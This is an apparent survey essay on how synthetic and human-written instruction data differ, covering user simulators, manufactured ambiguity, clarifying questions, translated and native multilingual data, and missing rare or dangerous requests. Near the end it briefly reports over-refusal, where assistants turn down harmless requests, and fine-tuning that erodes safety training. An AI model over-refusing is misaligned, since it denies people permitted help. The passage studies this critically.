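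These participants were also acting, with the customer's details on the screen and no purifier to return, yet they still gave information in fragments. On the car-search site, invited writers produced queries nearly as long as a model's. This may be because someone in a conversation can wait for the next question, while someone writing a search query has to include everything at once. If so, asking people to hold conversations would produce more realistic gaps in their requests than asking them to write isolated instructions.

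The researchers also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back after errors. The share of its words in the first two turns fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the 32% for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7% and further from the 6% for people, and its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

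### Is a trained simulator more realistic?

The overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, averages the four behavioural dimensions with two other components. One is how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. UserLM-8b scored well below the best role-played simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, which conflicts with the results of Naous and colleagues.

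| | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

UserLM-8b did worse on every component. It gave too much specific information, with 4.8 codes, numbers or email addresses per turn compared with 2.6 for people. It also sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

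Much of the conflict probably comes from the difference in tasks. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to work from a one-sentence summary because they found that a model given a fully detailed goal simply repeated it. τ-bench gives its customers exact names, order numbers and conditions, the kind of detail that UserLM's training avoided. The teams also used different reference groups, as one compared simulators with people using a chatbot for their own purposes and the other with paid role-players.

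All four specially trained simulators in the customer-service study, including UserLM-8b, produced agent success rates below the 63.6% seen with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions rather than to realism. The same objection applies to the fall from 74.6% to 57.4%. An assistant will succeed less often if a simulator is realistically vague, but also if it fails to convey the task. Naous and colleagues had no human users on those tasks, so they couldn't tell which caused the fall.

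*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compared 24 user simulators with WildChat users on coding and writing. Each simulator received a summary of a real user's goal and held its own conversation about it. A model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how specific the requests were and when the user gave background. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

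The main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the proportions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, while UserLM-8b scored 0.349. On writing, UserLM-8b was closest at 0.411, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466. But UserLM-8b's training data overlapped with the conversations in the test, so its lead on writing may not carry over to other users.

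A second trained simulator, HumanLM-opinion, shows how little these rankings transfer. It was almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, at 0.247, yet came last of all 31 simulators on the customer-service index, at 46.9. A developer choosing a simulator would need to test it on the intended kind of conversation. (Whether the choice affects an assistant trained with it is a separate matter.)

Role-played simulators do tend to say too much too early, but both comparisons found that they differ from people more in style, which weakens the complaint about ambiguity. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators matched people relatively well on how they made requests and gave context, but less well on communication style and the function of each message, such as informing or confirming. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lacked the terse, businesslike manner of many real coders and added thanks and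 pleasantries. In the customer-service study, GPT-4o scored 84.4 on information pattern but only 31.5 on style.

All of these simulators had a goal to reveal or withhold, unlike the generators in Self-Instruct and Magpie. If one of those generators writes "Make this shorter", there is no intended word limit for it to leave out. Whoever writes the response therefore can't know which reading is right or check whether the student would have asked the right question.

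### Making the gaps on purpose

Developers can avoid that problem by removing part of a complete request, because they then know what the user was supposed to want. This is also the obvious reply to the complaint that models leave out ambiguity, since developers can make incomplete requests when they need them.

Pu and colleagues do this for long agent tasks. In LHAW, a model first divides a task's instructions into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It rates each piece from 0 to 1 for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and the procedure ranks pieces by

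$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

A critical piece that nobody could guess scores 1, and an equally critical piece with a guessability of 0.5 scores 0.5. A model then deletes high-scoring pieces or replaces them with vague wording, and agents attempt each altered task several times. The missing piece was critical if the agents always fail, and they could infer it if they always succeed in the same way.

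Deleting a detail from a request can easily produce a different task instead of an ambiguous one, and these trials catch that mistake. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Pu and colleagues rejected 18 of 233 altered tasks from one benchmark for this reason. They also noticed that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than deletion. Agents confidently pick a file when a request says "the file", but they may ask for clarification when it doesn't mention a file at all.

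The gaps do make the tasks harder. On 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% in at least one of three attempts, compared with 100% of the originals. When it could ask a simulated user for the missing facts, it solved 78%. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the researchers filled half of the set with tasks that agents had always failed.

A general weakness of manufactured gaps is that the designer decides how common they are. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of questions about tables, creates them by dropping details such as the city or district from question templates. About 80% of its 25,105 questions are underspecified because its designers set targets for each group. A student model trained on such a mixture could learn to expect a gap in nearly every request. Pu and colleagues also chose their proportions, and they list a comparison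 with human-curated ambiguity as future work.

### Does deletion reproduce what people omit?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, took the unusual approach of starting with details that people had actually left out of their queries. For two weeks, they collected the queries that three junior researchers put to a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report. They found 203 cases in which a researcher read the answer and then rewrote the query. In 176 of them, the final query contained information missing from the first.

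| What the first query lacked | Share of the 176 pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | The period, place or population |
| Terminology | 37% | The precise technical term |
| Preferences | 33% | The comparison or format wanted |

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one of these. GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of information from the researchers' final queries. GPT-4o had to tell the resulting model-made query from the researcher's own first query. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

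This is the best support for the idea that deletion can imitate people, but it has limits beyond the small number of users. The model edited queries that people had written, so much of the human wording was already there. The judge was also a model, and human readers might have noticed more. The models in Chalkidis's test rated synthetic prompts as more realistic than real ones. The method also could only find omissions that a researcher later noticed and corrected.

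A larger problem appeared when Wen and colleagues applied the method to existing benchmarks. Deletion can remove only what the complete request contains. In a sample of 500 queries from one benchmark, they could remove a scope limit from 274 and a technical term from 238, but a preference from only 27, whereas people had omitted preferences in a third of the real pairs. If the complete requests came from a model or an exam-like benchmark, the hidden goals may lack the personal details that real users forget to mention.

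The rewriting replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", which makes the query look like it came from someone who doesn't know the technical term, but it left the rest of an expert's question intact. A person who doesn't know the term may also misunderstand the subject, choose a misleading word or ask about the wrong thing.

Models asked to write ambiguous questions from scratch can produce questions that only look ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) used models to generate questions meant to require clarification from an assistant that searches documents. For many of them, the earlier conversation already made clear who or what the question referred to. "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?" is ambiguous after a discussion of several Dadaist artists, but not if the conversation has mentioned only one. The researchers had to check the questions by hand, and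 they describe that review as essential.

### Noisy wording is a different problem

A simpler way to make instructions messier is to corrupt their wording. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined about 123,000 training examples from three datasets, including Dolly, and added six kinds of noise to the instructions: deleting common words such as "the", deleting random words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words and adding spelling mistakes. Most of these changes affected a quarter of the words in an instruction. They trained four models on mixtures in which the share of noisy instructions ranged from none to all.

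The benefits were mostly small and uneven. When all the test instructions were noisy, Llama-3.1 70B scored 72.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on noisy instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% when half of them were noisy. But it had scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning, so adding noise mainly prevented the drop that clean training caused.

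The results on the maths benchmark look unreliable. After training on clean data, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 80.6% on the original questions, 12.6% when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy, and 44.6% when all of them were. More noise should not make a test that much easier. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Even without that oddity, the experiment covers only part of what makes real requests difficult. The test noise came from the same six procedures as the training noise, so the gains may not carry over to real typing. More importantly, a damaged instruction usually still contains enough to recover its meaning. "Translate sentence French" is clumsy but clear. Alajrami and colleagues also kept the original responses, so their student models learned to answer as though the instruction were intact. That is sensible for a spelling mistake, but if the missing words included the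 user's budget, the same training would teach the models to guess it.

### Teaching a model to ask

When a request is ambiguous, who writes the response matters as much as who writes the request. A student model trained on vague requests from WildChat and the chatbots' original answers will learn to guess what users mean if the chatbots did. Developers who use real requests for their ambiguity therefore still need someone to write or reward good responses to them.

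Current assistants don't reliably ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but rarely responded to them with a clarifying question. Wen and colleagues found that deep research agents most often showed no sign of noticing a gap, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In LHAW, models varied widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 used the question tool in 97% of attempts on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another. Asking more isn't always better, since a model acting as judge found excessive clarification in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something.

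Reinforcement learning can reward both the decision to ask a clarifying question and the choice of question. *SpeakRL* (2025) does this with a judge model that scores each question's quality, and reports higher task success and shorter conversations. Asking can shorten a conversation when a good question saves several rounds of correction.

*CLAIM* (2026) offers the clearest counterexample to the idea that people must label the ambiguity. It sends a request to several models and measures how much their answers disagree, using entropy:

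$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of models that give answer $k$. If ten models agree, the entropy is 0. If five give one answer and five another, it is about 0.69. The method uses this signal to build synthetic training data on when to clarify, then trains a model with supervised and reinforcement learning. The result was a stable clarification strategy that generalised, without any manually labelled data.

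Disagreement between models is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but it could miss the cases that matter most. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. If ten models all interpret "football" as the American game, the entropy is 0 and the student learns not to ask which game the user means, even though a British user would mean soccer.

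*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) combines real and synthetic data for the task of working out which object a person means in a conversation. Of 11,082 real training episodes, two-thirds needed no clarifying question, a quarter needed one and only 162 needed three. To provide more practice on the harder cases, the researchers built new episodes from real ambiguous turns until there were 7,405 episodes for each number of questions from zero to three. About 98% of the three-question episodes were therefore synthetic, but all of them were based on something a real person had said.

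The synthetic episodes imitated real ones closely but not perfectly. A simple classifier using only short word sequences could tell them apart slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 to 0.63 where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers used the synthetic episodes only for the first, supervised stage. Reinforcement learning and every reported test used real episodes. That order makes sense, because three-quarters of the episodes in the balanced set needed a question, compared with a third of the real ones. A model trained only on the balanced set might ask far too often, and it can learn from the real episodes how often people need to be asked.

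## What happens to cultural knowledge when a model writes the instructions?

The complaint that model-written instructions lack cultural detail conflates language, local facts and local norms. The answer to a request for a rhyming word depends on the language, because words that rhyme in English usually don't rhyme in translation. Whether a homeowner in Thailand needs a permit to extend a balcony depends on Thai law, whatever language the homeowner asks in. ChatGPT answered this question incorrectly in *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025). Someone who wants to politely decline a manager's invitation may need different advice in Tokyo than in Texas, because the norms differ.

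A dataset can be in fluent German and still reflect American culture. For example, a request for Thanksgiving side dishes is still about an American holiday after a faultless translation. Developers who want data in another language can pay native speakers to write it, translate English data, or have a model generate it directly in that language. They have translated both human-written English data, such as Dolly, and model-written data, such as Alpaca.

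### Native and translated data in 2024

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, ran an early controlled comparison of native and translated data. Their native data came from Aya, a year-long project in which volunteers around the world wrote instructions and responses in their own languages. It gave them 3,854 examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated data, they drew equal numbers from Aya's English portion and translated them once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's language model Command R. They then trained eight base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one language and one version of the data at a time. People wrote the original text for both sets, so the experiment compares local with imported data and doesn't test human against model authorship.

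The results for one of the larger models, Qwen1.5-7B, show how much depended on the test:

| Test | Origin of the questions | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, exam questions | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| TyDi QA, questions about articles | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| XQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | Translated from English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
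| MGSM, school maths | Translated from English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Translated from English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Open questions, scored by GPT-4-Turbo out of 250 | Translated from English | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

Translation appeared to do almost no harm on maths and MMLU, but serious harm on XQuAD. The choice of judge also affected the results. When Command R+ scored the same open questions, native data was only slightly ahead, and only for the bigger models.

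Lost cultural knowledge explains this pattern poorly. XQuAD showed one of the largest gaps, even though it supplies the passage containing the answer, so a student needs no local facts. Local knowledge should matter most on open questions that people originally wrote in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, but native data had no advantage there under either judge. Different people wrote the English and non-English parts of Aya, and they may have preferred different response lengths or styles, which could change exact-match scores a lot.

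Chen and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from bad translation. They translated the native Chinese data into English and back, which keeps the Chinese subject matter but adds two rounds of translation errors. On CMMLU, models trained on this data beat models trained on translated English data in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. On the Russian test, models trained on twice-translated data did better in only six of ten. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than clumsy wording. The Chinese results support that conclusion, but the Russian results add little to it.

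In another experiment, they repeated the training with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) a hundred times lower. On CMMLU, Qwen1.5-7B then scored 72.0 with native data and 71.9 with either translation, almost the same as the best earlier result. If native examples had been teaching the model about China, gentler training on translated English shouldn't have caught up. The translated data seems instead to have damaged what the model already knew. On XQuAD, though, the lower rate raised both translated scores to about 30 but reduced the native score from 34.9 to 30.7, so the native examples had been adding something there.

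### Later comparisons

Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues later built a much larger native set of 35,014 Thai instruction-response pairs. Thai annotators wrote the pairs from Thai web pages about law, finance, medicine and retail, and specialists checked the legal, financial and medical pairs. The researchers then trained three models on either 30,000 translated Alpaca examples or 15,000 of those plus 15,000 native ones.

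| Student model | Native Thai test: translated only | Native Thai test: half native | Translated tests: translated only | Translated tests: half native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 42.2% | 47.7% | 44.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.7% | 56.7% | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| SEA-LIONv2-8B | 49.7% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 44.5% |

Again, the gain was large on the native test and small on the translated tests. But the native test shared its source websites, annotators and formatting rules with the native training data, so part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the expected kind of answer. More translated data could also lower scores on the native test. Gemma's fell from 46.6% with 10,000 translated examples to 32.7% with 30,000. Llama's score fell too, but the score of SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asian languages, did not.

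Human authorship alone didn't solve the problem. Gemma scored 40.3% with 15,000 translated examples from Dolly, a human-written dataset. Replacing half of them with native Thai examples raised the score to 55.1%.

The same test most clearly separates language skill from local knowledge. Before any extra training, Google's Gemini 2.0 correctly answered 78.5% of general open questions in Thai but only 62.1% of those specific to Thailand. On closed questions, which normally come with a passage containing the answer, it scored 97.5% on the general ones and 96.2% on the Thailand-specific ones. This suggests that the model could read and write Thai well but lacked the local facts.

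Translation can also break the task itself. In *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), a model sorted 51,760 Alpaca examples by how translation would affect them. It classified 54% as suitable for direct translation, 25% as needing some part left untranslated, such as program code or a fixed label, and 21% as needing a new version in the target language. A translator may correct the ungrammatical sentence that the student is supposed to fix, and a sentence of exactly ten English words rarely has ten words in Finnish.

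They trained four small models separately in each of 50 European languages and regional varieties. On instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, average accuracy was 30.9% before the training, 21.7% after training on direct translations and 34.9% after training on the repaired data. But on a separate test, direct translation raised word overlap with reference answers from 0.124 to 0.203, so a team that tracked only word overlap would have thought the translated data was helping.

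Some of the improvement came from a final edit by a recent model, Gemma 4, which checked each example for errors and awkward language. Without that edit, accuracy was 31.2%. A simpler method, used to build the 2023 dataset Bactrian-X, is to translate the instruction and have GPT-3.5 write a new response in the target language. On the 20 languages where Sant and colleagues could compare the two methods, models trained on the Alpaca portion of Bactrian-X scored 40.1%, against 38.5% for those trained on the repaired data. Much of the harm from translation may therefore come from translating the responses.

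### Where a model learns local facts

Ma and colleagues took the same approach in Japanese. After finding that real users' instructions worked well in English, they translated about 454,000 of them into Japanese and had openly available models write Japanese responses. They compared the resulting dataset with Ja-Self-Instruct, in which GPT-4 wrote both the instructions and the responses in Japanese. On the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.64 after training on the translated set and 3.85 after training on Ja-Self-Instruct. The other four student models also did better with the translated set.

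The translated set had nearly nine times as many pairs as the model-written one, and a different model wrote its responses, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the human-written requests. The choice of response model matters a lot. The student scored 5.64 with responses by Gemma-2-27B, but 5.05 when Llama-3.1-405B answered the same instructions. For another student, Gemma-2-9B, the same swap lowered the score from 6.49 to 5.14. The experiment does show that a large set of translated instructions with good responses can work well in Japanese.

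The more useful result for culture comes from a follow-up that separated instruction tuning from further pretraining on Japanese text. (Scores here run from 0 to 1.)

| Training added to Llama-3.1-8B | Japanese conversation test | Japanese academic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Japanese instruction tuning | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Further pretraining on Japanese | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.49 |

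Instruction tuning made the model far better at conversation and hardly changed its score on academic tasks, while further pretraining did the reverse. On the conversation test, the model did well in writing, role play and science with instruction tuning alone. Its answers in the humanities category, which covers Japanese history, finance and social manners, improved mainly with further pretraining.

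This is good evidence against the idea that a model learns a culture from its instruction data. If a model has read little about Japanese history, several hundred thousand requests in Japanese won't make up for it. An important limit is that these requests were translated from English speakers' requests, so they presumably contained very little about Japan. The experiment therefore shows only that putting requests into Japanese doesn't teach a model about Japan, and 450,000 requests from people in Japan might have had a different effect. MT-Bench is also small, with 80 conversations across eight categories in the original version.

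Work on Norwegian suggests the same. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares models pretrained on native Norwegian text with models pretrained on translated text. The models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. The two sets of text also came from different sources, so translation may not explain the whole difference. The paper recommends using translated text alongside native text, because the translated text adds general knowledge that carries over between languages.

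Instruction data could still affect whether a model *uses* the local knowledge it has. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 questions about everyday life in Indonesia. It got about 90% right with multiple-choice options and 75% without them. Most of its wrong answers were too general for a question about Indonesia. For example, it could pick out the song that people must sing during the moment of silence at a flag ceremony, but it didn't name the right one when it had no options to choose from. Some drop is normal, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. But instruction tuning could plausibly create or correct a habit of giving generic answers.

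### Questions from models and from native speakers

That study's main purpose was to compare ways of writing the questions. Putri and colleagues recruited 12 native speakers from Java and Bali to write multiple-choice questions in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. They gave the writers 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions from the same concepts. For a third set, models adapted existing English questions to Indonesia, and Google's translation service turned the results into Sundanese.

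| Share of questions without any error | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | 75.3% | 15.2% |
| Generated by GPT-4 Turbo | 68.7% | 51.0% |

In Indonesian, many of the faults in the generated questions were small typing errors. In Sundanese, direct generation was far better than adaptation and translation, but about half the questions still had faults. Almost a third of the sets of answer options contained words in the wrong language.

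The adapted questions show how a model can swap in local references without knowing the place well. It sensibly changed "snow" to volcanic ashfall, but it changed "beaver" and many other concepts to the Komodo dragon, by far its most common replacement. In a trial run, the model replaced "bald eagle" with a real bird, the Javan hawk-eagle, in Indonesian, but in Sundanese it made up one whose name means roughly "flower eagle".

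More of the generated questions were correct than were specific to the local culture. Given the concept of crackers, a native speaker wrote a question about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind of cracker, while GPT-4 Turbo generated one about the usual main ingredient of crackers. The human questions used 8,596 different words and the generated ones 6,677, but this overstates the difference because the human set was about a third larger. Language models generally did better on the generated questions than on the human ones, though the gap was smaller for the best models.

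People also helped GPT-4 Turbo by choosing the concepts. A generator without such a list would have to generate *kerupuk* without being given it. However, GPT-4 Turbo dates from late 2023, and newer models may write better Sundanese. The human questions cost more than $3,000 for about 3,000 questions, which is affordable for a test but expensive for a training set of several hundred thousand examples. Putri and colleagues suggest that people could correct generated questions instead of writing them all.

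### Giving the generator local material

Researchers have tried to make model-written or translated instructions more local in two main ways. One relies on cultural knowledge already in the model that generates the data. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, started with English requests from real users and translated up to 10,000 of them into each of 12 languages, including Welsh, Basque and Ukrainian. Gemma 3 then rewrote each request to make it more natural, better suited to the local culture, or harder, and wrote the responses. In their example, a question about Thanksgiving food first becomes one about *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and then one about Christmas in Germany.

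| Instructions used in training | Global-MMLU | Local exams | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| More natural wording | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 |
| Adapted to the culture | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 |
| Made harder | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |

Better wording alone did very little on these tests. Cultural adaptation did much more. On Global-MMLU, it improved results by 7% on culture-sensitive questions and 2% on the rest, as one would hope. But it also raised the maths score by almost ten points, which cultural knowledge doesn't explain. On questions from local academic and professional exams, making the requests harder worked as well as making them local. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something more general, such as clearer requests that draw out better responses. Mora and colleagues also had no comparable native data to test against, so their results show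 an improvement over plain translation but not how close it comes to matching such data.

This approach also can't supply facts that the rewriting model lacks. The alternative is to give the generator local documents. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) did this in *UPDESH* for 13 languages of India and its neighbours. For one part of their dataset, a large Qwen model wrote instructions and responses from Wikipedia pages in each language, including 26,800 cultural items such as festivals, foods and religious practices. The other part contains reasoning problems translated from English, on the theory that maths and logic depend less on culture.

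Native speakers of five of the languages checked 2,000 generated examples. They gave about 10,000 ratings on a three-point scale, and only 27 of these were the lowest score. That is a strong result for languages such as Assamese, although a three-point scale doesn't distinguish much between acceptable and excellent.

The researchers then trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on several datasets and had the resulting models answer practical questions from people in India. GPT-4o picked the better answer in each of about 92,000 comparisons.

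| Training data | Share of comparisons won | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| UPDESH, shorter training texts | 71.1% | 1696 |
| IndicAlign | 66.9% | 1659 |
| UPDESH | 61.8% | 1607 |
| UPDESH, Wikipedia-based part only | 52.1% | 1483 |
| UPDESH, translated part only | 46.4% | 1537 |
| Bactrian-X | 26.2% | 1311 |
| Aya Collection (sample) | 8.8% | 1208 |

Elo ratings and the share of comparisons won rank the Wikipedia-based and translated parts differently. Elo ratings change after every comparison and can depend on the order. Each of these two models took part in 26,400 comparisons, so the share won is probably the safer guide, and by that measure the Wikipedia-based data was modestly better. Both parts together beat either alone. IndicAlign, the strongest rival, is also a mixture, made up of translations, conversations generated from India-related Wikipedia pages and crowdsourced contributions.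 The Aya Collection, which came last, contains many translations and differs from the native Aya data that Chen and colleagues used.

On standard tests of text generation, the Wikipedia-based part averages 32.0 and the translated part 1.8. This gap is weak evidence about culture, because the tests covered translation and summarisation, and only the Wikipedia-based part included practice at those tasks.

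Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) had already applied a similar idea to a model that handles images in *PANGEA*. They collected web images with short captions in many languages, and a model discarded the roughly 60% that had no link to a particular country. Gemini then wrote longer captions and instructions in the matching language. The original captions mattered because they contained facts the picture alone might not reveal, such as that a model building was Shanghai Disneyland.

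A generator grounded in documents reflects local culture only as well as those documents do. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia has gaps in its coverage of some Indian communities, so their data may favour well-documented urban practices over rural and minority ones. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a broader form of grounding that draws on web pages and uses a classifier to find those about India. The project produced 540 billion tokens of Indian-language text for pretraining, the stage at which Ma and colleagues saw cultural knowledge improve.

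### Who can judge a local answer

The evidence about norms is much thinner than the evidence about facts. An exam question on Thai law has a correct answer, but whether a reply is suitably polite is a matter of judgement. Preference data from native speakers would be an obvious way to teach that judgement, but most of the experiments above used a model as the judge instead.

To test how well that works, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues had Thai annotators rank several models' responses to 1,200 instructions and had three leading models score the same responses. Agreement between the models and the annotators, measured by Kendall's tau (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order), was at most 0.126. The response GPT-4.1 scored highest was also the annotators' favourite 48.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 0.011 to 0.127, so the annotators probably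 disagreed among themselves too. Preference data from three Thai speakers may not represent what Thai speakers in general prefer.

Chitale and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with native speakers on 96% to 98% of judgements about toxic content, but on only 45% to 60% of judgements about fluency and whether a speaker stayed in character. When Mora and colleagues had people compare responses, the people preferred the model trained on adapted and harder requests. But the researchers could arrange this in only two languages, both with plenty of data, where a model judge is presumably most reliable.

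Languages with very little written material online lack data for both training and testing. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes assistants for Wolof, a West African language. The developers combined native and bilingual sources with machine-translated instructions, and two native speakers rated a sample of 50 translated sentences for meaning and quality. Aya has a few thousand Wolof instructions that would have been useful for training, but the developers left them out because Aya is one of the few public tests of Wolof, and training on it would have invalidated the test.

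## Which unanswerable, rare or dangerous requests are missing?

An edge case usually means a request that few people make, but the harm a bad answer could do matters as much as rarity. A bad limerick in Latin wastes a minute of the user's time, while a bad answer to someone who is thinking about suicide could contribute to a death. Suppose one message in 10,000 is that serious, and a mistake there does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the assistant makes mistakes equally often on serious and ordinary messages, that one message accounts for about as much expected harm as all the others together. A training set that matched real traffic would contain very few such requests, and generators tend to produce even fewer.

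Other requests are common in real traffic and look unusual only because datasets leave them out. The main example is questions the assistant has no way of answering.

### How requests drop out

Developers who want an assistant for a particular organisation often give a model the organisation's documents and have it write questions about them. Every question then has an answer in some document, so the set has no questions to which the assistant should reply that it doesn't know. The instructions that Chitale and colleagues generated from Wikipedia pages presumably have the same limit.

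Dangerous requests drop out because developers train generators to avoid harmful content. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note in *How I Aligned Your Model* that a heavily safety-trained model is likely to refuse even to translate or paraphrase a harmful request. Magpie's generator had no such task to refuse, but it still produced very few dangerous requests. When Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the data, it flagged less than 1%, mostly for specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. For suicide or self-harm, it flagged about 60 of the three million examples from the smaller Llama-3 (0.002%) and about 40 of the million from the larger one (0.004%). The classifier looks for unsafe content, so it may have missed distressed messages that received sensible replies.

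Quality filters then remove some of the requests that remain. Evol-Instruct discards short apologies, and filtering by Magpie's reward scores can remove refusals. Six of Magpie's seven ready-made filter settings keep the longest responses, but a correct refusal or "I don't know" is usually short.

Filters affect human data too. The public version of WildChat's later release has 3.20 million conversations after its publishers removed 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the total. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses this cleaned version. Toxic conversations aren't necessarily dangerous, but a developer who chooses real logs because they include difficult users should check whether the toxic conversations have been removed.

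### What students asked

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* most clearly measures the unanswerable questions that a generator leaves out. The researchers were building a chatbot for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They used Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with a set of documents, to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and 89 students supplied 322 questions.

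| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | None | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the top three sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |

(The last two rows leave out student questions that had no source.)

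The students mostly asked about getting through the term. One generated question asks which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while the students wrote questions like "Timetable?"

Almost half of their questions needed live information or personal details, or were too ambiguous to match to one page. The paper describes these as needing live data or an explicit refusal, but some would call for a clarifying question instead. This group included many of the most popular questions. Fixed pages answered only 47% of the questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and electives.

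The bottom rows of the table show that the generated questions drew on three times as many sources as the students' did, which is evidence against the simple claim that synthetic questions have poor coverage. This is partly because there were 1,851 generated questions and only 165 student questions that had a source. Generating more questions added mainly new documents and revealed few new needs, since random samples of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. The generator covered the documents' contents thoroughly but had no information about what students wanted from them. It produced no questions in the academic calendar category, even though the calendar answered more student questions than any other source.

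The students' questions came from a survey rather than live traffic, and survey fatigue may have made them shorter. One person labelled each question, with joint review only of the less clear cases. The researchers also used the tool's default settings and didn't ask it for questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. The 0% in the table therefore reflects that setup, and a different prompt might have produced many such questions.

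### Refusing too little and too much

Safety training has to avoid both harmful compliance, where the assistant helps with something dangerous, and over-refusal, where it turns down a harmless request such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A student model trained only on harmful requests and refusals can easily learn to avoid harmful compliance by over-refusing.

Human-written data isn't always safer than synthetic data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested how further training on general data affects safety-trained models. In one condition, human data raised the harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while synthetic data raised them by only 0.06 and 0.01 on average. The researchers suggest that human text differs more from what the model would have written, so training on it changes the model more and can undo its safety training. This explanation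 concerns the responses rather than the requests. Synthetic data from small models also led to some of the worst results, so whether a person or a model wrote the data doesn't fully explain the differences in harmfulness.

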